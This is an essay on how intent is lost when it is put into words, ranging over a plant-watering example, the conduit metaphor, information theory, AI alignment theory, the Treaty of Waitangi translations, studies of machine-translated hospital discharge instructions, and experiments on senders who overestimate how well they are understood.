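# How intent is lost in translation, communication, instructions and tool design

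## What is lost when an intention is put into words

People who translate a text, send a message, give an order or build a tool have to turn what they want into something that another person or a machine can act on. The result often differs from what they wanted. Translators call this a mistranslation, engineers call it a requirements error and AI researchers call it misalignment, and the fields have mostly studied it separately.

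A few terms fit all of these cases. The *sender* is the person who specifies what should be done, and the *receiver* is the person or machine that acts on it. The *intent* is the outcome the sender wants, including conditions the sender has not stated and may never have thought of. The *specification* is whatever the sender turns the intent into: a text, an order, a rule, a test, or the score that a program learns to raise. The *specification gap* is the difference between the intent and the specification. *Translation loss* is the part of the intent that is lost when it is put into another language, medium or formal system.

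### One request in four stages

A woman leaving for two weeks asks her neighbour, "Could you water the plants while I'm away?" She wants to come home to healthy plants. The fern needs water every other day, the cactus needs none, and the tomatoes on the balcony need more in a heatwave. She would also be embarrassed if he gave up a weekend for any of it. Her request includes none of these details. He takes it to mean that he should water everything in the flat every other day, and he doesn't think of the balcony. He comes on Monday and Wednesday, misses Friday because he works late, and gives the plants twice as much water on Sunday. The second week goes much the same way.

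Part of her intention was lost at each step. Her note didn't mention the cactus, he didn't realize it covered the balcony, and then he missed Friday's watering. She came home to a rotten cactus, dead tomatoes and a brown fern, and she couldn't tell from the damage alone which step had failed, which matters because each failure has a different remedy. A longer note would have saved the cactus and a question from him would have saved the tomatoes, but different wording would not have saved the fern, because he worked late on Friday.

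The request itself can also be faulty in different ways. It is *ambiguous* if its words can be read in more than one way. For example, "the plants" may or may not include those on the balcony. It is *underspecified* if it leaves out something necessary, so that incompatible results all satisfy the words. The word "water" is clear, but a cup a day and a bucket a fortnight both count as watering. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies underspecification in AI language models and explicitly sets ambiguity aside. It illustrates underspecification with a guessing game in which a player knows only that the animal can swim. That clue is clear, but it isn't enough to choose between a penguin and a dolphin.

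A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they want. Suppose the woman leaves a moisture meter and asks her neighbour to keep the needle in the green band for every pot. Her request now has only one meaning and includes everything he needs to follow it. He can follow it exactly and the cactus will still rot, because soil that is damp enough for a fern is too damp for a cactus. Clearer wording would not help, because the problem is that she used the meter reading as a proxy for healthy plants.

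### Words as containers

The linguist Michael Reddy (1979), in *The conduit metaphor*, objected to describing meaning as something that sets out whole and loses pieces along the way, as we might naturally describe the woman's. He observed that English speakers "put" ideas "into" words, "get" them "across", and complain of sentences that are "hollow" or "empty". These expressions treat words as containers: the speaker inserts a thought, the words carry it through a conduit, and the listener takes it out. Reddy collected about 140 such expressions and found only 30 to 40 that avoid this picture.

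He contrasted it with a story about toolmakers. Several people live in a compound shaped like a wheel, each shut inside one sector. One sector has trees, another is mostly rock, and another has a swamp. The people can't visit each other or send each other objects. They can only pass sheets of paper through a machine at the hub, so they exchange drawings of useful tools.

Alex, who lives among trees, builds a wooden rake and sends drawings of it to Bob, Curt and Don. He doesn't specify wood, because it hasn't occurred to him that wood could be scarce or wrong for the job. Bob's sector is rocky, so he finds wood for the handle but makes the head of stone. Halfway through, he notices how heavy the tool will be and concludes that it must be for digging up rocks. He reduces the head to two big prongs, ends up with a pickaxe, and sends drawings of it to the others. Alex tries to build Bob's tool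 in wood, finds little use for it on his own ground, suspects that Bob has misunderstood, and draws the rake head again. Meanwhile, Curt has made a hoe for cutting roots in his swamp, and Don has made a gaff for fishing. With enough rounds of drawing and guessing, they can agree on what a rake is, but it takes a lot of work.

In this story, Bob receives every line that Alex drew, but he still has no rake because he lacks Alex's forest. The forest was never on the page, and Alex had no reason to think of drawing it. Nothing was lost in the sense of content disappearing between sender and receiver.

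Reddy thought that the container picture does practical harm because it makes communication seem to succeed automatically, with almost no work from the listener. McCarty (2006), in *problematic metaphors*, quoted the most provocative passage of Reddy's essay to a mailing list of humanities scholars. In it, Reddy writes, "There are no ideas whatsoever in any libraries". He argues that libraries hold patterns of marks, which readers with the right training can use as instructions for assembling thoughts that resemble the writer's. Without such readers, he argues, the books preserve only the opportunity to rebuild those thoughts.

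The idioms may not prove much about English speakers. In *The “Conduit Metaphor” Revisited*, Grady notes that the essay's examples came from instructors' comments on student essays, and he cites the linguist Claudia Brugman's objection that such an odd sample cannot support conclusions about a whole culture. He also argues that people use container language for more than communication. They say that tree rings "contain" the story of a region, or that a detective could not get much "out of" a shoeprint, even though nobody put a message in the shoeprint. Both points weaken the claim that a faulty theory of communication is built into English. They do not affect the story of the toolmakers, which does not depend on counting phrases.

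The word "loss" still applies in a narrower sense, and this kind of loss can be counted. A sender who means one thing and not another is making a distinction. If the receiver cannot make the same distinction from the message, that distinction is lost, whether or not words literally carry meaning.

### Four meanings and two words

Information theory, the mathematics of signalling that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures how much information a signal carries, regardless of what the signal means. The sender and receiver start with the same list of alternatives, and the signal helps the receiver narrow the list. One *bit* is the amount of information that cuts a list of equally likely alternatives in half.

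Suppose the woman could mean that her neighbour should water the plants in the flat or those on the balcony, daily or weekly, with all four meanings equally likely. Picking one out of four takes two halvings, so her meaning X amounts to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose also that their shared language has only two words, "inside" and "outside". If she says "inside", he still doesn't know whether she means daily or weekly, so he lacks log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The word Y therefore gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about X, a quantity called their *mutual information* and written I(X;Y). If he guesses, he will be right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time without the word.

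He might try to do better by thinking harder about the word. A theorem called the *data processing inequality* rules this out. Take a chain X → Y → Z, in which the last item Z depends on the first only by way of the middle one. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The information that Y and Z together give about X can be added up in either order, so I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), where the bar means "given". In a chain from X to Y to Z, Z adds nothing about X once Y is known, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Since I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, this proves the inequality I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) for any processing, random or not.

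Suppose the neighbour passes the job to his daughter, who speaks a much richer language, and tells her, "Water the plants in the flat every morning." Her instruction looks more exact than the one he received, but it is still right only half the time because "every morning" was his guess. Anyone further along, such as a translator or a programmer turning the sentence into a timer setting, can keep or lose the one bit that survived, but can't recover the lost bit from the sentence alone.

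To recover it, someone needs information that does not pass through the sentence. The neighbour might feel the soil. He might know how she treats her plants, and know that she knows he knows, which is the kind of shared background linguists call *common ground*. Or he might telephone and ask, "Every day?" Her yes or no supplies exactly the missing bit. The theorem still holds in all these cases because he is using information from outside the chain.

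Asking for missing information is a separate skill from solving a problem. Huang and colleagues tested it in language models with 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They withheld facts that the answer depended on and let the models ask for them one at a time. In one example, a swimming animal may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Telling all four apart takes three facts (whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers), although a yes to gills identifies the shark at once. The models generally recognised that facts were missing but underestimated how many. On logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high, and across the tests they often stopped asking too early. The models solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied every missing fact, so the difficulty was in asking for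 the facts rather than in using them.

That result has limits. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which is now the newest in its line. The setting also made the task easier, because in most of the tests the models chose from a fixed list of questions and a reliable source answered them. A plant owner on holiday may not answer the phone, and she may not know how often a fern needs water.

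A count of bits also ignores how much the information matters. Telling someone whether to water the plants daily or weekly takes one bit if both answers are equally likely. So does telling them whether to use the green watering can or the blue one, though that choice matters less to the plants. If daily watering is right 99 times in 100 and kills the plants the other time, a message that leaves out the exception lacks only about 0.08 bits.

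### Why not write everything down

The calculation assumed that the list of meanings was complete and that the woman knew which one was hers. Under those conditions, a longer specification would close a specification gap, but they usually don't hold, for three reasons.

One difficulty is that unforeseen cases arise. Suppose a woman asks her neighbour to water her fern while she is away, and he finds it standing in water because a pipe has burst in the flat upstairs. She had no intention about burst pipes to write down, and will form one when he calls. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a study of what AI systems should be made to follow, draws on a point from the philosopher Michael Bratman: intentions belong to larger plans, which people leave partial and fill in as they go. Gabriel adds that this becomes a persistent problem for a machine that works faster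 than anyone can direct it, and that such a machine will need sound defaults for situations in which its operator has no well-formed intention.

Tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot readily state, is also lost. The woman lifts a pot and feels from its weight whether the soil is dry. She gets it right every time but could not name the weight. Much of the background to a request is tacit too. She would never think to add that he should not break down the door if the key sticks. Gabriel similarly argues that an AI system may need to understand the culture, institutions and practices behind people's terms to grasp what they imply by them.

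Writing complete instructions also takes effort. Every independent yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible situations, so ten conditions make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. A general rule can cover many situations in a line, so the work is lighter than those figures suggest, but rules have exceptions and the exceptions interact. The neighbour also has to read the result, and he will skim a twelve-page note about plants. Economists give the effort of writing as one reason why contracts are incomplete. For two weeks of watering, a short note with some risk to the fern is probably the sensible choice, so part of the specification gap exists because closing it would not be worth the trouble.

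### What "intent" may refer to

Alex could always send another drawing, but leaving part of an intention unstated is riskier when nobody can step in afterwards. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) wrote that when two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose, and communication about that purpose is incomplete, unsatisfactory results must be expected. In his industrial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner may be bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene, Wiener warned, its users must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

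"Really desire" can mean several things, however. Gabriel separates six, and finds some difficulty with each.

| What the receiver follows | What the receiver does | The difficulty, according to Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got just what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People can intend foolish or harmful things, and in some situations they have formed no intention |
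| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Many different aims fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Good reasoning and full information are compatible with any end, including a cruel one |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | What is best for one person may wrong another |
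| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Someone has to choose the values, and people disagree about who may |

He prefers the last, values, because moral principles can combine some obedience to the person with limits on what the person may demand. Critics have found this option the least definite. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them? (2024)* calls his definition of values vague and hard to put into practice. It proposes a narrower definition, in which values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that only serve some further goal. Researchers can then ask people about choices they have made.

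Behaviour is a poor guide for a different reason. A neighbour who had watched the woman forget her plants for weeks could conclude that she likes them dry. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants (2024)* reports an emerging consensus that aligning AI systems with revealed preferences is not enough. One defect it lists is that preferences may themselves be underspecified. In that case, the wish is incomplete before anyone tries to put it into words.

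If intent means an outcome that includes conditions the sender has not thought of, it lies somewhere between expressed intentions and informed preferences. Where one draws the line affects what counts as a failure. Suppose a woman asks her neighbour to water her plants while she is away, and one of them is a cactus. If he follows her instructions, he waters the cactus, and by that standard he has done nothing wrong. If he follows her intentions, he leaves it dry. If he acts on her interests, he might give away her lilies, because she is allergic to them but keeps them anyway, and she would be furious when she came home.

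## A treaty in two languages, and translated hospital instructions

The British Crown and Māori chiefs, or *rangatira*, made the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, and it became the basis for Britain's colony in New Zealand. The treaty has an English text and a Māori text, te Tiriti o Waitangi, which differ on how much authority the chiefs gave up. The people who made the treaty left drafts, letters and an eyewitness account, so historians can follow what happened to its main terms almost hour by hour, but they still disagree about what either side intended.

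### One night's translation

Britain sent William Hobson, a naval captain, to negotiate for sovereignty over all or part of New Zealand, according to Te Ara, the country's national encyclopedia. He landed in the Bay of Islands on 29 January 1840 and drew up notes for the treaty with his secretary, James Freeman. When Hobson fell ill, James Busby, formerly Britain's official Resident there, added considerably to them. Neither Hobson nor Freeman had legal training or much understanding of Māori, according to *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*, Archives New Zealand's bilingual guide to the texts.

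At four in the afternoon on 4 February, Hobson took the English draft to the missionary Henry Williams and asked for a Māori version for a meeting at ten the next morning. Williams and his 21-year-old son Edward worked through the night. Hobson came to check the translation at nine, and they made one change after discussing it. Williams had written *huihuinga* for the assembly of chiefs, but Busby preferred *whakaminenga*, the word used in the chiefs' 1835 Declaration of Independence. Hobson then presented the treaty to about 500 Māori and 200 Pākehā (Europeans). Missionaries did most of the translating between them.

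William Colenso, the mission's printer, wrote down much of what people said. By his account, he interrupted the signing on 6 February to ask Hobson whether the chiefs understood the articles. Hobson replied that he had done all he could, and the signing went on.

Between 43 and 46 rangatira signed at Waitangi that day, and another 70 signed at Waimate and Mangungu within the week. They and Hobson signed the Māori text. Copies then went round the country, and about 540 people signed in all, only 39 of them on a copy in English.

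Accounts differ on where the official English text came from. According to NZHistory's *Gathering signatures from around the country*, Williams translated the Māori back into English around 6 February, and this became the official version. The Treaty Resource Centre (2023), which produces teaching material on the treaty, says a law clerk rewrote the draft in legal language in May. Either way, comparing the two texts may not show exactly what Williams changed that night, because he may have worked from slightly different English.

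### Governorship, chieftainship and mana

The table shows the disputed terms side by side. The last column uses the back-translation by the Māori scholar Hugh Kawharu, which Archives New Zealand publishes.

| Term | English text | Māori text | Kawharu's English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1: what the chiefs give the Queen | "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | *te kāwanatanga katoa* | "the complete government over their land" |
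| Article 2: what the chiefs keep | "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of lands, estates, forests, fisheries and other properties | *te tino rangatiratanga* over lands, villages and *taonga* | "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship" over lands, villages and all their treasures |
| Article 2: land sales | The Crown gets an "exclusive right of Preemption" | *te hokonga*, the buying and selling | The chiefs "will sell land to the Queen" at an agreed price |

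Missionaries had recently coined *kāwanatanga* from *kāwana*, a Māori pronunciation of "governor", and *-tanga*, an ending that works much like "-ship". Māori readers in 1840 had never lived under a governor. They knew of the governors of New South Wales, and they knew the word *kāwana* from the missionaries' scriptures, which use it for Pontius Pilate.

*Rangatiratanga* adds the same ending to the word for a chief, and *tino* is an intensifier meaning something like "full". *Rangatiratanga* was a much weightier word, which the missionaries had used for "kingdom" in the Lord's Prayer and which stands for "independence" in the title of the 1835 Declaration. "Possession" is narrower, since a farmer in Kent has exclusive possession of his fields and still has to obey Parliament. A chief's *rangatiratanga* included authority over the people who lived on the land.

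The Declaration matters because Busby drafted it, Williams translated it, and about half of the men who signed at Waitangi on 6 February had signed it too. Its English text has "all sovereign power and authority", which is *ko te Kingitanga ko te mana* in the Māori, roughly kingship and *mana*, a chief's authority and standing. The chiefs also declared that only people they had appointed could carry out any function of government (*kāwanatanga* in the Māori). A chief who remembered the Declaration could therefore take kāwanatanga to be something that people with mana grant and supervise. If the treaty had said that the chiefs were giving up mana, the argument goes, they would have understood what Britain wanted and might well have refused.

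That is a good argument about one word, but the rest of the sentence supports the opposite reading. In Kawharu's version, the chiefs give the Queen "complete" government "absolutely" and "for ever", which are strong terms for a limited grant of power over settlers.

### What the chiefs agreed to

The historian Ruth Ross made the Māori text central to the argument in a 1972 article, *Te Tiriti o Waitangi: Texts and Translations*. She pointed out that almost all the chiefs had signed the Māori text, while lawyers and historians had been interpreting the English one. She thought the treaty was hasty and inexpert work, and argued that *mana* would have conveyed "sovereignty" far better. According to Newsroom's *What the hell happened at Waitangi?* (2023), historians had dismissed her research when she first did it two decades earlier, but the article later helped establish the Waitangi Tribunal,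 the commission that inquires into Māori claims against the Crown.

Williams may have chosen *kāwanatanga* because he was rushed, or he may have wanted a mild word. The Treaty Resource Centre takes the second view, saying that father and son "substantially altered the draft" so that Māori would find it more acceptable. The encyclopedia article *Treaty of Waitangi* describes a stronger version, in which Williams worded both texts so that neither side would notice the contradictions. He knew the word *mana*, having used it for sovereign authority less than five years before. Yet when Busby, who had drafted the Declaration, checked the new text against its vocabulary at nine in the morning, he corrected *huihuinga* and left *kāwanatanga* unchanged. The choice of word doesn't show whether both men wanted the softer term or neither saw a problem with it.

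The Waitangi Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) summarises its report of that year on the districts where the treaty was first signed. The Tribunal accepted that Britain had meant to acquire the power to make and enforce law over both Māori and Pākehā, but found that Hobson and his agents did not explain this. They spoke of controlling British subjects and protecting Māori, and told the rangatira that they would keep their full chiefly authority. The rangatira therefore agreed to share power with a governor who would be their equal and have a different sphere of influence. How this would work where the two populations mixed was to be negotiated later, case by case. The NZ Herald notes that earlier Tribunal reports had said Māori did cede sovereignty, so the 2014 finding reversed the Tribunal's position. The Tribunal made no finding on how the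 Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises today.

Critics answer with the chiefs' own speeches. *Chiefs understood that ceding sovereignty meant British rule*, by Hobson's Pledge, a group that campaigns against separate Māori political rights, relies on Colenso's record of 5 February and on statements that chiefs made at a conference at Kohimarama in 1860. In Colenso's account, the chief Te Kemara objected to a governor who would be high up while he was down low, so he clearly saw that British rule could put him under someone else's authority. But he also said that he might agree if they were all to be equals, and the Tribunal found that the chiefs asked for and received assurances of equality before they signed. His speech therefore supports both sides, depending on what one thinks he heard between objecting and signing. The Kohimarama speeches are weaker evidence about 1840 because the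 chiefs gave them twenty years later, at a conference that the governor had called.

In *The English Text of the Treaty of Waitangi* (2022), the lawyer and historian Ned Fletcher argues that the drafters of the English text saw British sovereignty as compatible with Māori self-government, so the two texts agree. He explains in the Otago Daily Times' *A land for its people* that "sovereignty" did not mean in 1840 what later readers took it to mean, and that the Māori text spelled out what British officials already understood. One of his thesis supervisors writes in CathNews' *The Treaty, in English or Māori, is still our best way forward* (2023) that, on this view, the cession of sovereignty did not impose English law on Māori.

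Fletcher and the Tribunal largely agree on what the chiefs kept, but disagree about what Britain wanted. The Tribunal holds that Britain wanted more than Hobson explained, and that the specification gap opened during that week's translation and speeches. If Fletcher is right, there was little gap in 1840, and it opened as later governments read the word "sovereignty" in a stronger sense, much as Bob interpreted Alex's drawing of a rake to suit his own rocky ground. His account depends on Hobson, Busby and the officials in London having shared one idea of sovereignty, but evidence of what the London officials thought is only indirect evidence of what the men who wrote the draft thought.

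### Reading a text against its drafter

In 1865 the politician James FitzGerald asked whether the treaty was what the chiefs had signed or what Hobson had meant them to sign, a question the NZ Herald recalled during the recent debate. Lawyers have an old rule for such disputes, *contra proferentem*, or "against the one who puts it forward". If an insurance policy excludes "floods" and a burst water main fills the cellar, a court that finds the word ambiguous will prefer the reading that favours the policyholder. The insurer chose the word and could have clarified it, while the policyholder may not have known it had a second reading.

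Both reasons are stronger when one party drafts in a language the other cannot read. In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), the US Supreme Court held that courts should read treaties with Native American tribes as the tribes would naturally have understood them. The Waitangi Tribunal reasoned similarly that because Britain drafted and explained the treaty, it had to make its intentions "absolutely clear", and that the agreement consists only of what the rangatira were prepared to accept based on what they heard. According to extracts in its *Relevant findings from Wai 1040 Te Paparahi o Te Raki*, the Tribunal also gives special weight to the Māori text because the rangatira signed and understood it and Hobson signed it too.

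The rule holds the sender responsible for a specification gap, but it doesn't help anyone discover what the sender meant, and there are other approaches. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which does not govern a treaty this old, two equally authentic texts are presumed to have the same meaning, and if they differ, the interpreter looks for the reading that best reconciles them. Under ordinary contract law, a court sometimes finds that there was no agreement at all. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer and a seller agreed on cotton arriving from Bombay on the ship *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, one sailing in October and the other in December. Each man said he had meant a different one, and the seller could not enforce the contract. Applying that approach to Waitangi would leave New Zealand without a treaty, which hardly anyone in the dispute wants.

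New Zealand's Parliament passed the Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975, which set up the Waitangi Tribunal to judge the Crown's conduct against the treaty's "principles" rather than its exact wording. According to the Tribunal's *Meaning of the treaty*, it also decides issues raised by differences between the texts. The courts have since developed those principles, which include partnership and good faith. In 2024 the ACT party, a junior partner in the governing coalition, introduced a Treaty Principles Bill to replace them with three principles set by statute. The first was that the government has full power to govern and Parliament has full power to make laws. The bill drew about 300,000 written submissions, about nine in ten of them opposed. Parliament voted it down by 112 votes to 11 on 10 April 2025.

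The vote did not settle the older argument. In December 2025 the Tribunal released another volume on the north. Te Ao Māori News' *Tribunal* (2025) reported the Tribunal's finding that in the twentieth century the Crown systematically denied Māori there the tino rangatiratanga that the treaty had guaranteed. Historians still disagree too. In *One Faith, One Love, One Law*, Wyatt (2026) argues that Ross's interpretation fails in key areas and that the Tribunal still relies on it.

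### What an honest translator cannot avoid

Even with a month to work and no motive except accuracy, Williams would have had to add some details and drop others when translating the English. The linguist Roman Jakobson explained why in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959). He argued that any language can express anything, if necessary with a borrowed word or a roundabout phrase, but that languages differ in what they *force* a speaker to convey.

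His example is the English sentence "I hired a worker". A Russian translator has to choose a verb form that shows whether the hiring was completed and a noun that shows whether the worker was a man or a woman, but the English specifies neither. Russian also has no articles, so the difference between "a worker" and "the worker" is lost unless the translator adds words to keep it. If the translator can't ask, he has to guess, just as the neighbour with only two words to go on had to guess between daily and weekly watering. A reader of the Russian can't tell that the worker's sex was a guess.

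*Kāwanatanga* was a different kind of problem, because Māori grammar didn't force Williams to use it. On Jakobson's view, he could have written a longer sentence in Māori about laws, courts and who would have to obey them. He may have used the single word because of haste, policy or a belief that it was enough.

The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" fit the scene equally well, because all three are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could try asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate "the same",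 and changing that translation can make the answers fit any of the three readings. Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could each fit everything speakers would ever say and still give conflicting translations of countless sentences.

He also claimed that there is no fact about which manual is right, and most critics disagree with him on this. Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, including theories in physics, and nobody concludes from this that physics has no facts. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because both manuals would remain acceptable even if we knew every physical truth about the world. Whether one accepts his reply depends mostly on whether one thinks there are facts about meaning beyond the facts about behaviour and physics.

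The treaty dispute can be explained without a claim as strong as Quine's, because the two readings of article 1 predict different behaviour, whereas his translation manuals agree on everything that speakers would say or do. Someone could have asked the chiefs in February 1840 whether the Governor would be allowed to hang a Māori for killing another Māori on Māori land. A yes would have supported "sovereignty", and a no "governorship".

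### Measuring translation loss in hospitals

The treaty translation of 4 February 1840 is a single case, so it can't be used to estimate how often translators make errors. Researchers can measure an error rate for discharge instructions, the written directions that patients take home from hospital. US rules require a qualified human translator to review machine translations of such documents when accuracy is essential, but professional translation often takes days, and many patients get only the English version.

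Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, divided 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The hospital's informatics staff had preferred Azure, which only translates, to a general language model because they feared that the model would invent content. Other professional translators then scored each section without knowing whether a person or the program had translated it.

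An error counted as clinically impactful if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient. In one such error, a reminder to check the position of a nasogastric tube before each feeding became a reminder about a "test tube". In another, a warning to parents that surgery might cause "changes in sensation" became "changes in poetry". One translation of an asthma plan kept the line "I do not feel good" but left out the medicines to take.

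| Language | Sections with such an error: professional | Sections: machine | Whole instructions with at least one: professional | Whole instructions: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 12% | 24% |
| Vietnamese | 14% | 41% | 38% | 82% |
| Chinese | 20% | 52% | 59% | 88% |
| Somali | 13% | 92% | 32% | 97% |

In Spanish, the machine did about as well as the professionals. The difference for whole instructions, four against eight out of 34, could easily be chance. In Somali, the machine was close to useless. The professionals' error rates were surprisingly high too. A translator who gets most sections right can still give most families instructions that contain a mistake. One Chinese section in five had a serious error, and an average instruction has between four and five sections. If errors fell independently, about 60% of instructions would contain at least one, which is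 close to the 59% the graders found.

These are judgements of what an error might do, and nobody followed the families to see what happened. The graders weren't told the source of each translation, but clumsy phrasing may have revealed which ones came from a machine.

Newer results conflict with the Chinese figures in particular. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a conference abstract, covers 53 emergency instructions in Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese. Google Translate and GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, came close enough to professionals on most measures, including every measure in Chinese, and clinically significant errors were about as frequent across methods. The abstract allowed a gap of half a point on a five-point scale, compared with 0.2 points in Seattle. The wider limit doesn't explain the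 conflict, because the Seattle gap in Chinese was about 0.9 points for fluency, meaning and severity, which is more than either limit. The systems, source texts and graders also differed, and any of these differences could be responsible.

In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, translate 100 instructions into Spanish. Reviewers flagged one that translated "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*. They accepted it on a second look, since Spanish has several words for a concussion and the natural choice depends on where the reader is from.

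In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested what human review adds to machine translation. They compared three versions of 20 instructions from a children's hospital, translated into six languages. GPT-4o produced the first, a professional translator produced the second, and a different professional corrected GPT-4o's translation to produce the third. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the versions without knowing which was which. In Armenian, the uncorrected machine version averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, the professional version 3.6 and the corrected version 3.9. Across all the languages, raters preferred the corrected version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%. Correcting took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with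 16.8 for translating from scratch.

Editing saved the least time where the machine translation was poor and the editor had to rewrite it. Armenian corrections took 11.2 minutes, not clearly less than the 13.0 for a fresh translation. In Somali, editors spent only 3.9 minutes on each text, although GPT-4o had done badly in that language too. The corrected Somali versions scored below the professional ones for completeness and fluency. Perhaps the editors trusted the draft too much, a risk that Brewster and colleagues mention in general terms, but the study wasn't designed to test that. It also reports ratings rather than error rates, so it doesn't show how many of the Seattle errors an editor would have caught. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are several generations old, and current models may do better.

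An editor in this arrangement compares the translation with the English. If the doctor forgot to write down how long to continue a medicine, that information will be missing in all six languages, and a translation that matches the English will still get full marks. An accurate translation also does not ensure that a parent gives the right dose, even from a label in their own language.

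## Messages that senders wrongly think were understood

Senders tend to overestimate how often receivers understand their messages, even when both share a language. The usual evidence is three psychology experiments in which people predicted how often someone else would work out what they meant, and researchers compared the predictions with the results.

### Tapping, speaking and typing

Newton (1990), in her Stanford doctoral dissertation *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, paired "tappers" with "listeners". Each tapper picked a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday to You", from a list of 25 and tapped its rhythm on a table for the listener to name. According to a popular account by Chip and Dan Heath, reproduced in part in The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, the tappers predicted that listeners would name 50% of the songs, but listeners named three of the 120 songs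 tapped, or 2.5%.

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, gave speakers sentences with two meanings, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", and a picture showing which meaning to convey. The picture might show a man on foot chasing a woman who is cycling. The speaker said the sentence aloud to a listener and then judged whether the listener had understood the intended meaning. Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but the actual rate was 61%.

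In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), students sent each other sincere and sarcastic statements about everyday subjects like campus food, either by e-mail or by voice. The receivers had to judge whether each statement was sincere or sarcastic, so guessing would give 50%. Senders expected the receivers to judge 78% of the e-mailed statements correctly, but the receivers got 56% right.

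| Experiment | What the sender predicted | What the receiver achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Newton: tapped songs | 50% | 2.5% |
| Keysar and Henly: ambiguous sentences | 72% | 61% |
| Kruger and colleagues: sarcasm by e-mail | 78% | 56% |
| Kruger and colleagues: sarcasm by voice | 78% | 73% |

Newton's result is the most famous, but it is the least like ordinary communication because knocking on a table leaves out the melody and the words. The two rows on sarcasm are more informative. Senders were nearly right about how well receivers would detect sarcasm by voice. They made the same prediction for e-mail, but receivers did little better than guessing because e-mail removed most of what distinguished a sarcastic remark from a sincere one.

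### Why knowing the message gets in the way

Someone tapping out a song hears the tune, and perhaps the words, in her head, while the listener hears only knocks. To predict accurately whether the listener will recognize the song, the tapper would have to hear only the knocks too, and she can't do this just by deciding to. People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, a difficulty that economists and psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. Psychologists call one form of it the *illusion of transparency*, in which people overestimate how visible their own intentions or feelings are to others.

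Kruger and colleagues tested this explanation. If senders are overconfident because they "hear" the sarcasm while they type, hearing the same words in another tone should reduce their overconfidence. The researchers had some senders read their sarcastic messages aloud sincerely and their sincere ones sarcastically before predicting, and those senders were less overconfident.

Third parties who know what a message means also overestimate how clear it is to others. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Illusion of Transparency* describes an experiment in which Mark eats at a restaurant that June recommended and leaves her a message calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". Of the people who knew that Mark had eaten badly, 59% thought June would notice sarcasm, compared with 3% of those who knew he had eaten well. June got the same message in both cases and didn't know how the dinner had gone. In another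 experiment the essay describes, people learned that the forgotten idiom "the goose hangs high" meant either that things look good or that they look gloomy. Each group thought someone who didn't know the phrase would guess the meaning that group had just learned. Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues (2012) similarly found that people who already knew which single word a distorted recording contained overestimated how many of their peers would recognise it.

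Keysar and Henly also had people overhear the speakers, and told these overhearers what each speaker meant. The overhearers knew as much as the speakers did, but they didn't systematically overestimate how well the listener would understand. So knowing the intended meaning doesn't seem to fully explain why speakers overestimate.

Keysar proposed that speakers also have an illusion of control. In the University of Chicago Chronicle, he compared them to people who think a lottery ticket has a better chance of winning because they picked the numbers. Speakers in the experiment believed their intonation had conveyed the meaning, even after a warning. They were overconfident more often about sentences with an ambiguous structure, where stress and pauses might help, than about sentences with an ambiguous word. They seem to have recognized that pronunciation can't show which meaning of a word like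 "bank" is intended.

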